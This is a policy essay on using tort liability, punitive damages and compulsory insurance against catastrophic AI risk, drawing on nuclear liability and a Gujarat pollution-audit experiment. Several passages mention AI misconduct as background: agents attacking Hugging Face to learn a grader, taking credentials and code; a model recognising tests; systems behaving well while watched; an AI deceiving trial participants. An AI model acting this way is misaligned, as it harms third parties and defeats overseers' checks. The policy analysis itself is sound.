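Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when its assets and insurance are too small to pay for the harm it can cause. Even a trillion-dollar company is judgment-proof against a large enough catastrophe. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a company has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the point where the damages would bankrupt it. Strict liability does not solve this, because a court can collect no more than the company has, and a bad enough catastrophe might leave no working courts.

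### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes combining strict liability and compulsory insurance with punitive damages for smaller accidents. A developer might be unable to pay for the harm a catastrophe causes, so the punitive damages would collect that money earlier, through accidents the developer can pay for.

American courts already apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The activity must be uncommon and carry a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks that training and deploying AI with unpredictable abilities qualifies, since few companies do it and nobody knows how to make it reliably safe.

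Courts may not agree to treat frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity subject to strict liability. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, accept that it could qualify, but note that courts are reluctant to add to the list of such activities and usually don't apply strict liability to a dangerous object after its maker has sold it. The issue of sale would not arise in a test like OpenAI's in July, because the company was still running the agents itself, but stolen credentials and copied code may not count as physical harm. In a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil called this change a fairly modest one to ask of courts but said he did not expect them to make it on their present course.

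SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, is narrower. It would make the developer liable when an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen it.

Punitive damages are money a court awards beyond the victim's loss, to punish or deter. Weil would award them when an accident could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug, fails to find enough volunteers honestly, and deceives or coerces people into taking part. The participants fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but before the trial the developer could not have been confident that such a system would do nothing worse.

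In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would then receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Weil has also suggested that some of the punitive damages could go to someone other than the victims.

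The same method can restore the $9 billion a year missing from the invented example. If smaller accidents of a related kind have a 1% yearly chance, each must carry

$9 billion ÷ 0.01 = $900 billion

in extra damages. If they have a 10% chance, each must carry $90 billion. Either way, the developer now expects to lose $10 billion a year in total, and the $3 billion precaution is worth taking.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's general formula for one victim's share:

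*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ).

Here *N* is the expected harm for which no court could collect damages, *C*ₚ is the victim's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total loss that the developer should have expected from smaller accidents. The last fraction measures how much precautions against this kind of accident also reduce the catastrophic risk, compared with the average accident. *E*ₚ is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the accident also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%. An accident caused by an AI system deceiving its overseers would therefore carry higher punitive damages than one caused by an ordinary software fault.

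Weil suggests that a court could estimate *C*ₜ by adding up the harm the system has done. This works if accidents are frequent, but it makes the award too small if the accident was unlikely. The $2 billion in the clinical trial case is enough only if some accident like it was almost certain. If the chance was one in ten, the award would have to be $20 billion for the developer's expected liability to be $2 billion.

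Weil would also have legislatures require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy its model. Weil told AXRP that policies currently cover at most around $10 billion, which would pay for about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that American regulators use. In his paper, he assumed a limit of $1 trillion. He would start from a low figure and let developers prove that they can buy more. Some states, including California, do not allow insurance against punitive damages, so the new law would have to permit it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), by the researcher Cristian Trout, proposes capping developers' liability so that insurers can cover it, as American law does for nuclear power.

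### The limits on punitive damages

These awards would be far larger than American courts normally allow. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurance company faced $145 million in punitive damages, awarded by a jury, on top of $1 million in compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award and said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process. It added that more than four times the compensation might be close to the limit and, according to FindLaw, suggested a lower ratio still where the compensation is already substantial.

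The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in Weil's clinical trial example is 200 to 1, higher than the ratio the court rejected. At nine to one, the participants could receive $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5% of the $2 billion in the example. In the trillion-dollar example, the smaller accident would itself have to be a disaster for the punitive damages to fall within the limits.

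| Yearly chance of a smaller accident | Extra damages needed | Victims' loss that gives a ratio of 9 to 1 | Victims' loss that gives a ratio of 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $900 billion | $100 billion | $225 billion |
| 10% | $90 billion | $10 billion | $22.5 billion |

The US Supreme Court allows judges to consider potential harm as well as actual harm. In 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But the potential harm has to be harm to the plaintiff, and most of the people an AI catastrophe would injure would not be plaintiffs in the case. In 2007 the court also held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for injuring people outside the case.

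State law adds further obstacles. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a developer that was merely careless, or not at fault at all, would not have to pay them. Many states also cap the amount, according to the Institute for Legal Reform (2023), which campaigns for limits on such awards.

Weil replies that requiring malice makes little sense if the purpose of punitive damages is deterrence. If only one victim in ten sues, for example, the company pays for only a tenth of the harm it causes, and multiplying the award by ten would correct this whether or not anyone was malicious. Economists have argued this for decades, but courts have not followed them, so Weil expects that legislatures would have to act. A statute would warn developers in advance, which might answer part of the Supreme Court's concern about fairness. But he told AXRP that legislatures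 almost never make it easier to sue, and a state statute cannot override the constitution.

### Pricing a catastrophe that did not happen

The jury would also have to decide how large the catastrophic risk had been. Weil suggests that experts begin with specific ways the system could have caused a catastrophe. For each, testers would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that a capable system would have done it.

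Suppose there was a 10% chance that a system could design a dangerous virus, and a 1% chance that it would have helped someone do so if it could. The combined chance is 1 in 1,000. Suppose there was also a 2% chance that it could disable power grids, and a 5% chance that it would have done so if it could. That chance is also 1 in 1,000. If each disaster would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is about $2 billion, the same as in the clinical trial case. This is a minimum, because nobody can list every possible disaster.

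The figure could be too low because damages for deaths, in almost every state, leave out the value of life to the person who died. Weil told AXRP that, taken literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, though he doubts a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would go that far.

The jury has to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before the accident. Weil says the accident can help experts choose which disasters to examine but should not change the probabilities they give. He also argues that juries are better placed than regulators because they know how the system failed. These claims are hard to combine in practice. A failure can show what the developer should have known, but jurors who know about it will struggle to judge the risk as if they didn't.

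OpenAI could argue that its agents' attack on Hugging Face never carried much danger of a wider catastrophe, because they were only trying to learn how a grader worked. Weil would accept such a defence only from a developer that could show it had been confident, when it acted, that its system's aims were narrow. Nobody had established these agents' aims before the attack.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects the estimates to be improvised and to vary widely, and suspects that developers would find good lawyers a safer investment than safety work. Weil answers that individual juries can be wrong as long as their awards are not consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. In the invented example, even if awards averaged a quarter of the correct size, the developer would still expect to lose $3.25 billion a year,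 enough to justify the $3 billion precaution. However, experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by much more than a factor of four.

Weil adds that any policy on AI risk needs an estimate of that risk, and that a regulator must also know which precautions work. This is a fair reply to people who would regulate instead, but it doesn't help a judge who has to explain why an award is $2 billion and not $20 million.

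### If no smaller accident comes first

Weil concedes that his proposal works badly if catastrophes come without warning. A system that can detect when people are watching might behave well until it can do something much worse. He calculates that 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe would let punitive damages cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but ten would cover only ten times that loss. The invented example has a 1% yearly chance of a smaller accident and ten such accidents for each catastrophe, and the $900 billion award already takes nearly everything the developer has. If the smaller accident were half as likely, the award would have to be $1.8 trillion, which the developer could not pay.

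According to Weil, the accidents do not have to happen as long as developers expect them. The July attack gives developers some reason to expect them, because it was a serious failure that did limited damage. It provides little evidence about other kinds of failure, such as a system that deliberately waits.

A developer could also prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and says the formula must therefore give heavy weight to how closely an accident is tied to the catastrophe. The formula also discourages the tactic because a developer that halves its accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk pays twice as much in punitive damages for each one that remains. But a developer that eliminates the accidents pays no punitive damages, even though the catastrophe is as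 likely as before.

### Managers who don't fear bankruptcy

A manager who owns shares can make a fortune if a risky model succeeds, but normally loses only the shares and the job if the company goes bankrupt. Other managers may believe their model is safe, as the managers who launched Challenger did. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. The companies that build and release most eagerly may be the ones that underestimate their risks.

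Weil relies on insurance here because a company must pay its premium now, whatever its managers believe about the future. An insurer may well be more cautious than an enthusiastic founder, but if its policy covers losses only up to $10 billion, it has no more reason than the founder to care about losses above that.

### Developers with few assets

An open-weight developer publishes its model's trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify the model and nobody can recall it. Suppose such a developer is worth $1 billion and creates the same 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss from the catastrophe is only $1 million a year, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Even if smaller accidents have a 10% yearly chance, the same limit means that punitive damages can add at most $100 million a year.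 The developer's total expected loss is then at most about 1% of the expected harm.

Weil thinks courts could plausibly hold a developer liable for harm done with a modified version of its model, but a judgment is worth little if there is nothing to collect. Compulsory insurance would help more, since the developer would need a policy before publishing the model, although this could amount to a ban on open models that insurers will not cover. The insurance requirement would not stop a developer abroad whose assets American courts cannot reach. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, also acknowledges that publishing a developer's methods may help rivals catch up and push the leaders to hurry, and that nobody could realistically sue the developer for the result.

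Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes an alternative scheme in which developers jointly pay the damages that one of them cannot afford, with riskier companies paying more. The scheme might estimate risk from computing power and revenue. Sharing the damages would bring in much more money, but a formula based mainly on size would charge a large careful developer as much as a large careless one.

Trout would have the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk. In the invented example, the fee would be about $10 billion a year, due even if no accident happened. The Supreme Court's ratio would not apply because the fee is not an award of damages. The risk estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers themselves, who would gain by understating the danger. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting that developer's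 fee.

### The cost to useful work

A developer under strict liability would bear all the harm it causes without receiving all the benefits it creates. Suppose a model would bring society $20 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected harm, and the developer would earn $6 billion from it. The developer would expect to pay $10 billion to earn $6 billion, so it would not build the model, even though society would have gained a net $10 billion. Van der Merwe and colleagues think strict liability is more likely than negligence to have this effect.

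Weil would address this with grants, tax credits and prizes, because letting every developer impose risks on strangers is a clumsy way to reward the useful ones. A subsidy of a little over $4 billion would make the model in this example viable. The argument is sound in principle, but a legislature could adopt the liability without the subsidy.

According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uncertainty about liability had caused a panic in the American insurance market by the 1980s. Makers of vaccines and aircraft, day-care providers and town governments could not afford insurance or could not get it. Insurers would find awards based on disasters that never happened even harder to predict.

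An economic model by Chen et al. supports part of Weil's case. In the model, making developers pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can benefit society even if it reduces research. But where developers can direct research specifically at extreme risks, liability cannot produce the best result, and regulation that limits those risks can do better.

### The case for ordinary negligence

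RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, explains what existing law means for developers whose models cause large-scale harm or help people cause it. Ramakrishnan also wrote the article with van der Merwe and Anderljung, which argues that ordinary negligence law already gives developers good reason to be careful. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, so courts don't need to invent a new rule for AI.

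The article gives the example of researchers who prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The developer could be liable for failing to guard against this. Negligence law also encourages precautions, because taking care lowers a developer's chance of losing in court as well as its chance of causing harm. Courts treat industry safety standards as strong evidence of what care requires, so a developer that falls behind its rivals' safety practices takes a legal risk.

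Weil's main objection is that courts ask too narrow a question. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger or the driver could have used a smaller car. In an AI case, he expects courts to ask whether the developer used well-established safety techniques, not whether it should have built the model at all. Hand's rule could in theory cover the decision to build the model, but the victim would still have to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make the system safe.

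A negligence rule can also discourage a developer from investigating its own risks, because a record of what it knew could help a victim prove carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring such investigations by law and counting them as evidence of care, or using strict liability for certain risks. They say the best mix of negligence and strict liability needs more study, and they do not claim that negligence is always better.

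Negligence liability does not solve the judgment-proof problem either. A court that found the trillion-dollar developer careless could still collect no more than a trillion dollars. Van der Merwe and colleagues would address this problem with regulation that requires precautions in advance, and would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. Weil doubts that regulators know enough to write rules that would make frontier AI safe, but he accepts that some rules could help if they do not replace liability.

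Judges may get some guidance from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow its summaries of the law, and Weil takes his definition of an abnormally dangerous activity from one of them. The institute now has a project on civil liability for AI, and Ramakrishnan is one of the scholars leading it, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

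## Capped and insured liability in the nuclear industry

Weil wants the law to make AI developers buy liability insurance, as American nuclear operators have had to do since the 1950s. The government wanted private companies to build reactors, but none could pay for a severe accident, and insurers had no past accidents to learn from. Insurers agreed to pool $60 million of cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 committed the government to another $500 million and capped liability for one accident at the combined $560 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* credits the cap with encouraging private investment. Congress later replaced the government's share with money from the industry.

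### Who pays after an accident

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own insurance | Its insurer | $500 million per site |
| The industry pool | Every operator, after the accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in all |
| A surcharge if the pool may run short | Every operator | Up to $7.9 million per reactor, about $750 million in all |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

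The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, counts 95 reactors in the pool, including one that has closed. The first three layers total about $16.3 billion.

If an accident costs the public $10 billion, the insurer pays the first $500 million and reactor operators share the other $9.5 billion through a pool, paying $100 million for each reactor. A company whose only reactor caused the accident pays 1% of the damage, the same as a company with one reactor a thousand miles away. The American Nuclear Society explains that operators pay into the pool only after an accident, in annual instalments.

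Victims depend on Congress for compensation for any damages above the cap. Congress has committed itself to considering further relief, but the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) notes that the law does not specify a source of funding.

### Why the operator answers for everyone

Most countries with nuclear power channel liability for reactor accidents to the operator, so victims can claim only from the operator, even if the reactor's manufacturer or the maker of a valve was at fault. American law gets a similar result through insurance, because the operator's cover pays even if a court finds a supplier liable. It also requires operators to give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radioactivity, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

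With channelling, victims know whom to claim from, and insurers can offer more cover on each policy. If twenty suppliers each bought a policy against the same accident, insurers would have to set aside money for all twenty and could offer less on each.

The drawback of capped liability is that suppliers have less to fear from an accident. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation, much as the operators at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. An engineer at the company that made both reactors had urged it to warn its customers, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island in time.

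### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The reactor building at Three Mile Island contained most of the radioactive material, so the public's claims were small. Insurance adjusters immediately advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*. Insurers later reimbursed lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. They had paid about $71 million by the time the litigation ended in 2003, well within the $140 million that the first layer of insurance provided at the time of the accident. The owner's loss was much larger, since cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion.

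Japan also channels liability to the operator and requires insurance, but it sets no cap. When reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the operator, TEPCO, had ¥120 billion of cover for the site. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much. To keep TEPCO from collapsing, the government set up a public body to supply it with money for victims, and in 2012 took a majority of TEPCO's voting shares. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators are repaying the money over decades, partly through electricity bills.

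Japan ended up with a system like the American one, in which the operator's competitors and the state help to pay, but its politicians had to improvise much of it after the accident. Victims in Japan had a legal right to full compensation, which Americans would not have above the cap. At 150 yen to the dollar, ¥10 trillion is about $67 billion, roughly four times what the American layers can raise.

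Unlimited liability did not make TEPCO careful enough. In 2008 its own staff calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and managers put off acting on the figure. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found Japan's nuclear industry had a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the 2011 accident.

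### Whether insurance made reactors safer

American reactors became more reliable after 1979. A typical reactor shut itself down because something had gone wrong about seven times in 1980, but less than once a year by the end of the 1990s. Insurers, the regulator and the operators all worked to improve reliability, and their effects are hard to separate.

American Nuclear Insurers sells the $500 million policies and administers the industry pool. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each premium according to what they find. But private insurers already covered Three Mile Island when the accident happened, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concedes that sceptics of this approach have a point. The industry pool gives operators even less reason to take care than the policies do, because it charges good and bad operators the same.

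The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stronger powers. It writes the safety rules, keeps inspectors at the plants and can shut a plant down.

Operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after they saw that one company's accident could ruin them all. Its inspection teams, which include staff on loan from other operators, grade each plant, and executives whose plants are badly run have to face their peers. This peer pressure has worked partly because the regulator backs it. Trout reports that INPO once got a plant owner's top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the regulator.

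Nuclear operators insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer they jointly own, which accepts only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums. It covers damage to the operators' own plants, not harm to the public. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about 14 times what the public received in compensation, so operators had a strong reason to prevent accidents regardless of the liability rules. AI developers have less of this motive. OpenAI, for example, still had its models and data centres after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

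Peer inspection has failed too. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The hole had taken years to form, and neither the regulator nor the industry's own inspectors had caught it. Operators also share an interest in avoiding bad publicity. According to Trout, when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and evidence damaging to both companies began to come out, other operators pressed them to settle.

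Liability insurers probably helped improve nuclear safety, but most of the improvement came after operators had begun to inspect one another under a regulator that could close them down. The best argument for the nuclear model therefore supports combining insurance, peer inspection and regulation.

### When insurers can reduce harm

Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for its accidents. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, asks when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. He first considers whether companies are taking too little care for reasons an insurer could correct.

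Trout thinks frontier developers are, especially when a rare and very costly accident would hurt people who are not their customers. Customers punish a company whose chatbot gives them false answers, but they have little reason to punish it for endangering strangers. One of his examples, published seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes.

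Competition also discourages safety research, because a developer pays for research whose results its rivals can copy. An insurer that covers all the rivals gains whenever any of them has fewer accidents, regardless of which one wins. American car insurers jointly fund crash tests for much the same reason. Trout adds that young companies with optimistic founders tend to neglect rare disasters, which insurers have long experience planning for.

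He differs from Weil on companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. He estimates that insurers can cover at most about $20 billion for one company, which the largest technology companies could pay themselves. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when he wrote, and Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that it was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which strengthens his point. But his point does not address Weil's worry about losses in the trillions.

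Whether insurers would actually make developers safer depends on a second set of conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A few large customers, each worth inspecting closely | Yes | Yes |
| Clear and strict liability | Yes, for severe accidents | No |
| Harm that appears soon after its cause | Partly, since cancers can take decades | Partly |
| Accidents, not deliberate misuse | Mostly | Partly, since criminals use models too |
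| A danger that changes slowly enough to study | Yes | No |
| A specialist insurer, ideally a mutual | Yes | Not for catastrophes |
| Little competition between insurers | Yes | No |
| Policies that must cover catastrophes | Yes | No |

Strict liability matters here because an insurer could otherwise cut its costs by helping a customer avoid blame rather than prevent harm. Some insurers that cover hacking have hired lawyers who keep the findings about a breach confidential. Under a negligence rule, an insurer that covered every developer might prefer low safety standards, because courts judge carelessness partly by what the rest of the industry does.

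Competition can discourage insurers from paying to make a customer safer, because the customer may then leave for a cheaper rival. It can also push insurers to sell cheap policies before studying the danger, which is tolerable when the possible losses are small but reckless when they could be catastrophic.

Frontier AI fully meets only the first condition. A legislature could create four of the others by imposing strict liability, requiring cover for catastrophes and arranging for one specialist insurer to provide it, but it could not easily slow the technology's rate of change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so last year's insurance claims are a poor guide to next year's.

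Some evidence suggests that insurance works better against disasters than against everyday harm. Studies that Trout cites found that it reduced large pollution accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. Its effect on small, frequent pollution was weak, and in one study insured firms did worse.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Most insurance coverage for harm caused by AI agents is unintended. Policies written for hacking, professional mistakes or general liability don't mention AI, but insurers may have to pay under them for what an agent does. Trout and colleagues call this "silent coverage". Insurers have usually not charged for this risk, and many seem not to have looked closely at it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing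 autonomous agents.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. With an exclusion, a business at least knows that it has no cover, but it has to bear the loss or buy a separate policy. Start-ups such as Armilla and Testudo and the established insurers Munich Re and Chubb sell such policies, mostly for small and medium losses.

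Insurers also worry that many customers could claim at once. More than 80% of business deployments depend on models from three companies, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims. A fire insurer can spread its risk over houses in different towns, but an AI insurer cannot do this if its customers all use the same model.

Catastrophes remain almost entirely uninsured. Trout says existing policies are almost certain to exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout and colleagues think cover in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. The project's lead author works in the business it would create, though the 36 other authors include academics, established insurers and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

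### Proposals that copy the nuclear model

Trout has argued that AI developers should bear strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. The developer alone would pay, up to a cap, even if others shared the blame. This would make the risk easier to insure. But a company that gives an AI agent control of a power station can also prevent accidents, and it would have less reason to do so if only the agent's developer could be sued.

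Trout's insurance requirement would apply to a few frontier developers and start at about $2 billion of cover for each. Policies could not exclude disasters such as an attack on critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive has little independence and would do nothing about the race between companies. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6–10% of the amount covered for policies of a few hundred million dollars. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. He expects that hardly anyone would sell cover above about $500 million.

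He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did. Developers would vote on how it was run, lend it engineers and pay for safety research together. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price. Rivals could also lawfully agree on safety standards through the mutual, if the law creating it protected them from antitrust claims. It is less certain that they would let one another's engineers inspect their most valuable secrets. Nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they had little to lose by sharing methods.

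Kierans and colleagues would have a federal body certify developers that documented their safety decisions thoroughly, and would cap certified developers' liability as a reward. This could attract companies that would fight a compulsory scheme. But a developer could earn the cap with good paperwork alone if the certifier didn't investigate thoroughly.

Trout and colleagues also suggest catastrophe bonds. Investors receive high interest, but if a specified disaster happens they lose some or all of their money, which pays for the damage. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has used such bonds against earthquakes. Seismologists can measure an earthquake within minutes, but lawyers could argue for years about whether an AI system had caused a blackout. The interest rate would give the public a rough price for the danger, but bondholders probably wouldn't send engineers to inspect a developer.

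Under shared residual liability, the other developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot. If a developer with $10 billion causes $50 billion of harm and its four competitors split the remaining $40 billion equally, each owes $10 billion. Each developer therefore has a reason to watch the others before any harm occurs. Price-Anderson's second layer works in much the same way. Congress added it in 1975, but operators did not seriously inspect one another until after Three Mile Island. Trout suspects that a bill that arrives only after an accident does not focus companies' attention on safety, and that premiums paid in advance work better.

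### Is the cap a subsidy?

A cap moves part of the cost of an accident from the industry to victims or taxpayers. As Kierans and colleagues put it, the cap "does not limit the actual risk of harm". If an American reactor caused $67 billion of harm, about $51 billion would fall outside the guaranteed layers. If the chance of such an accident were 1 in 10,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the cap would be worth about $5 million a year per reactor to the industry.

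Defenders of the cap reply that an electricity company would go bankrupt long before it had paid $67 billion, so victims could never collect the full amount under unlimited liability, whereas they can count on $16 billion from the pool. This argument is sound for nuclear operators but much weaker for the richest AI developers. A company worth $1 trillion could pay far more than $16 billion, and a cap at that level would excuse it from paying damages it could afford. Trout answers that beyond some point, greater liability no longer makes a company more careful. That may be true, but nobody knows where that point is for a frontier developer. A legislature could avoid the problem by requiring insurance without capping liability, though insurers would still limit their own policies.

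### Pricing without a record

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Trout looks at how insurers have coped with other rare disasters. The NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums that year, though their policies excluded many of the worst cases. Life insurers came through Covid-19 fairly well because they had planned for pandemics. Business interruption insurers had not, and suffered heavy losses. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger even with poor data, but do badly if they have not thought of it beforehand.

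He also points out that a government regulator would lack the same data. Even without an exact price, insurers can refuse to cover a company that skips a basic precaution, as they do with businesses that protect accounts with only a password. But a premium based only on a developer's size might lead the developer to release models less widely without taking more care.

Trout and colleagues would use safety test results in place of missing claims data. This is sensible for faults that tests can reveal, but less reassuring for a model like Astra, which often recognised that it was being tested.

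### Does insurance make companies careless?

Insurers can keep a customer careful by making it pay the first part of any loss, inspecting it, raising its premium or refusing to renew its policy. Where a scheme does none of this, the objection that it weakens the incentive to be careful is strong. The American fund for oil spills, for example, gets most of its money from a fixed tax per barrel, so a careful oil company pays as much per barrel as a careless one.

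An AI insurer would have to understand a developer's systems well enough to know which precautions to demand, and most people with that understanding work for developers. A mutual could borrow them, but they might be lenient with their own employers. Trout himself says that the threat of tougher government regulation helped keep the nuclear industry's inspectors honest. American frontier developers do not need a licence, so regulators cannot threaten to revoke it as they can with a nuclear operator.

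## Inspection by outsiders and by insiders: Gujarat's factories and Boeing

Engineers on loan from AI developers might go easy on their own employers, but outside inspectors can be just as unreliable if the company they inspect hires and pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the rules for auditors at about half of 473 factories, then measured the effects on the audits and on pollution.

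### How factories bought clean reports

Since 1996, Gujarat has required an annual audit from factories with a high potential to pollute. Under the original rules, each factory hired a certified auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke, and report to the regulator. No auditor could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. A factory that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

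Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors evidently didn't take all the samples and made up some of the results. Strict auditors would have lost customers to lenient ones. The regulator thought the audits were useless for enforcement and hardly looked at them. Factory owners went to court to end the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator never followed up on the reports, but they lost.

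### What the experiment changed

The factories were in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, and most made textiles. In 2009 the researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
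| Who checked the auditor | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of the readings |

Staff from the colleges made the repeat checks unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew how likely a check was but not where or when it would happen. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

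Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some factories still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 73% of factories emitted smoke particles at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The repeat checks found only 19% of factories in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors probably chose figures just below the limit because a very low reading would have looked suspicious or taken work to document.

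The same thing happened across all the pollutants that the researchers compared.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat checks | 56% | 62% |

The gap between the auditors' reports and the repeat checks fell from 29 percentage points to 5, a drop of about 80%. These figures also give a rough estimate of how reliable a clean report was. If the repeat checks were right, at most 56 of every 85 clean readings under the old rules were true, or 66%. Someone who ignored the auditor and assumed the factory was average would have put its chance of being clean at 56%, so the audit added little information. Under the new rules, up to 92% of the clean readings could have been true.

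Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more violations at the factories under the new rules, so the rules did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

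This pattern fits how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened the factory with closure or cut off its electricity in less than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had much less to fear from an honest auditor than one far over it.

The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. Part of the reduction comes from a few very dirty factories under the old rules, and the estimate fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had broken the rules before. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300.

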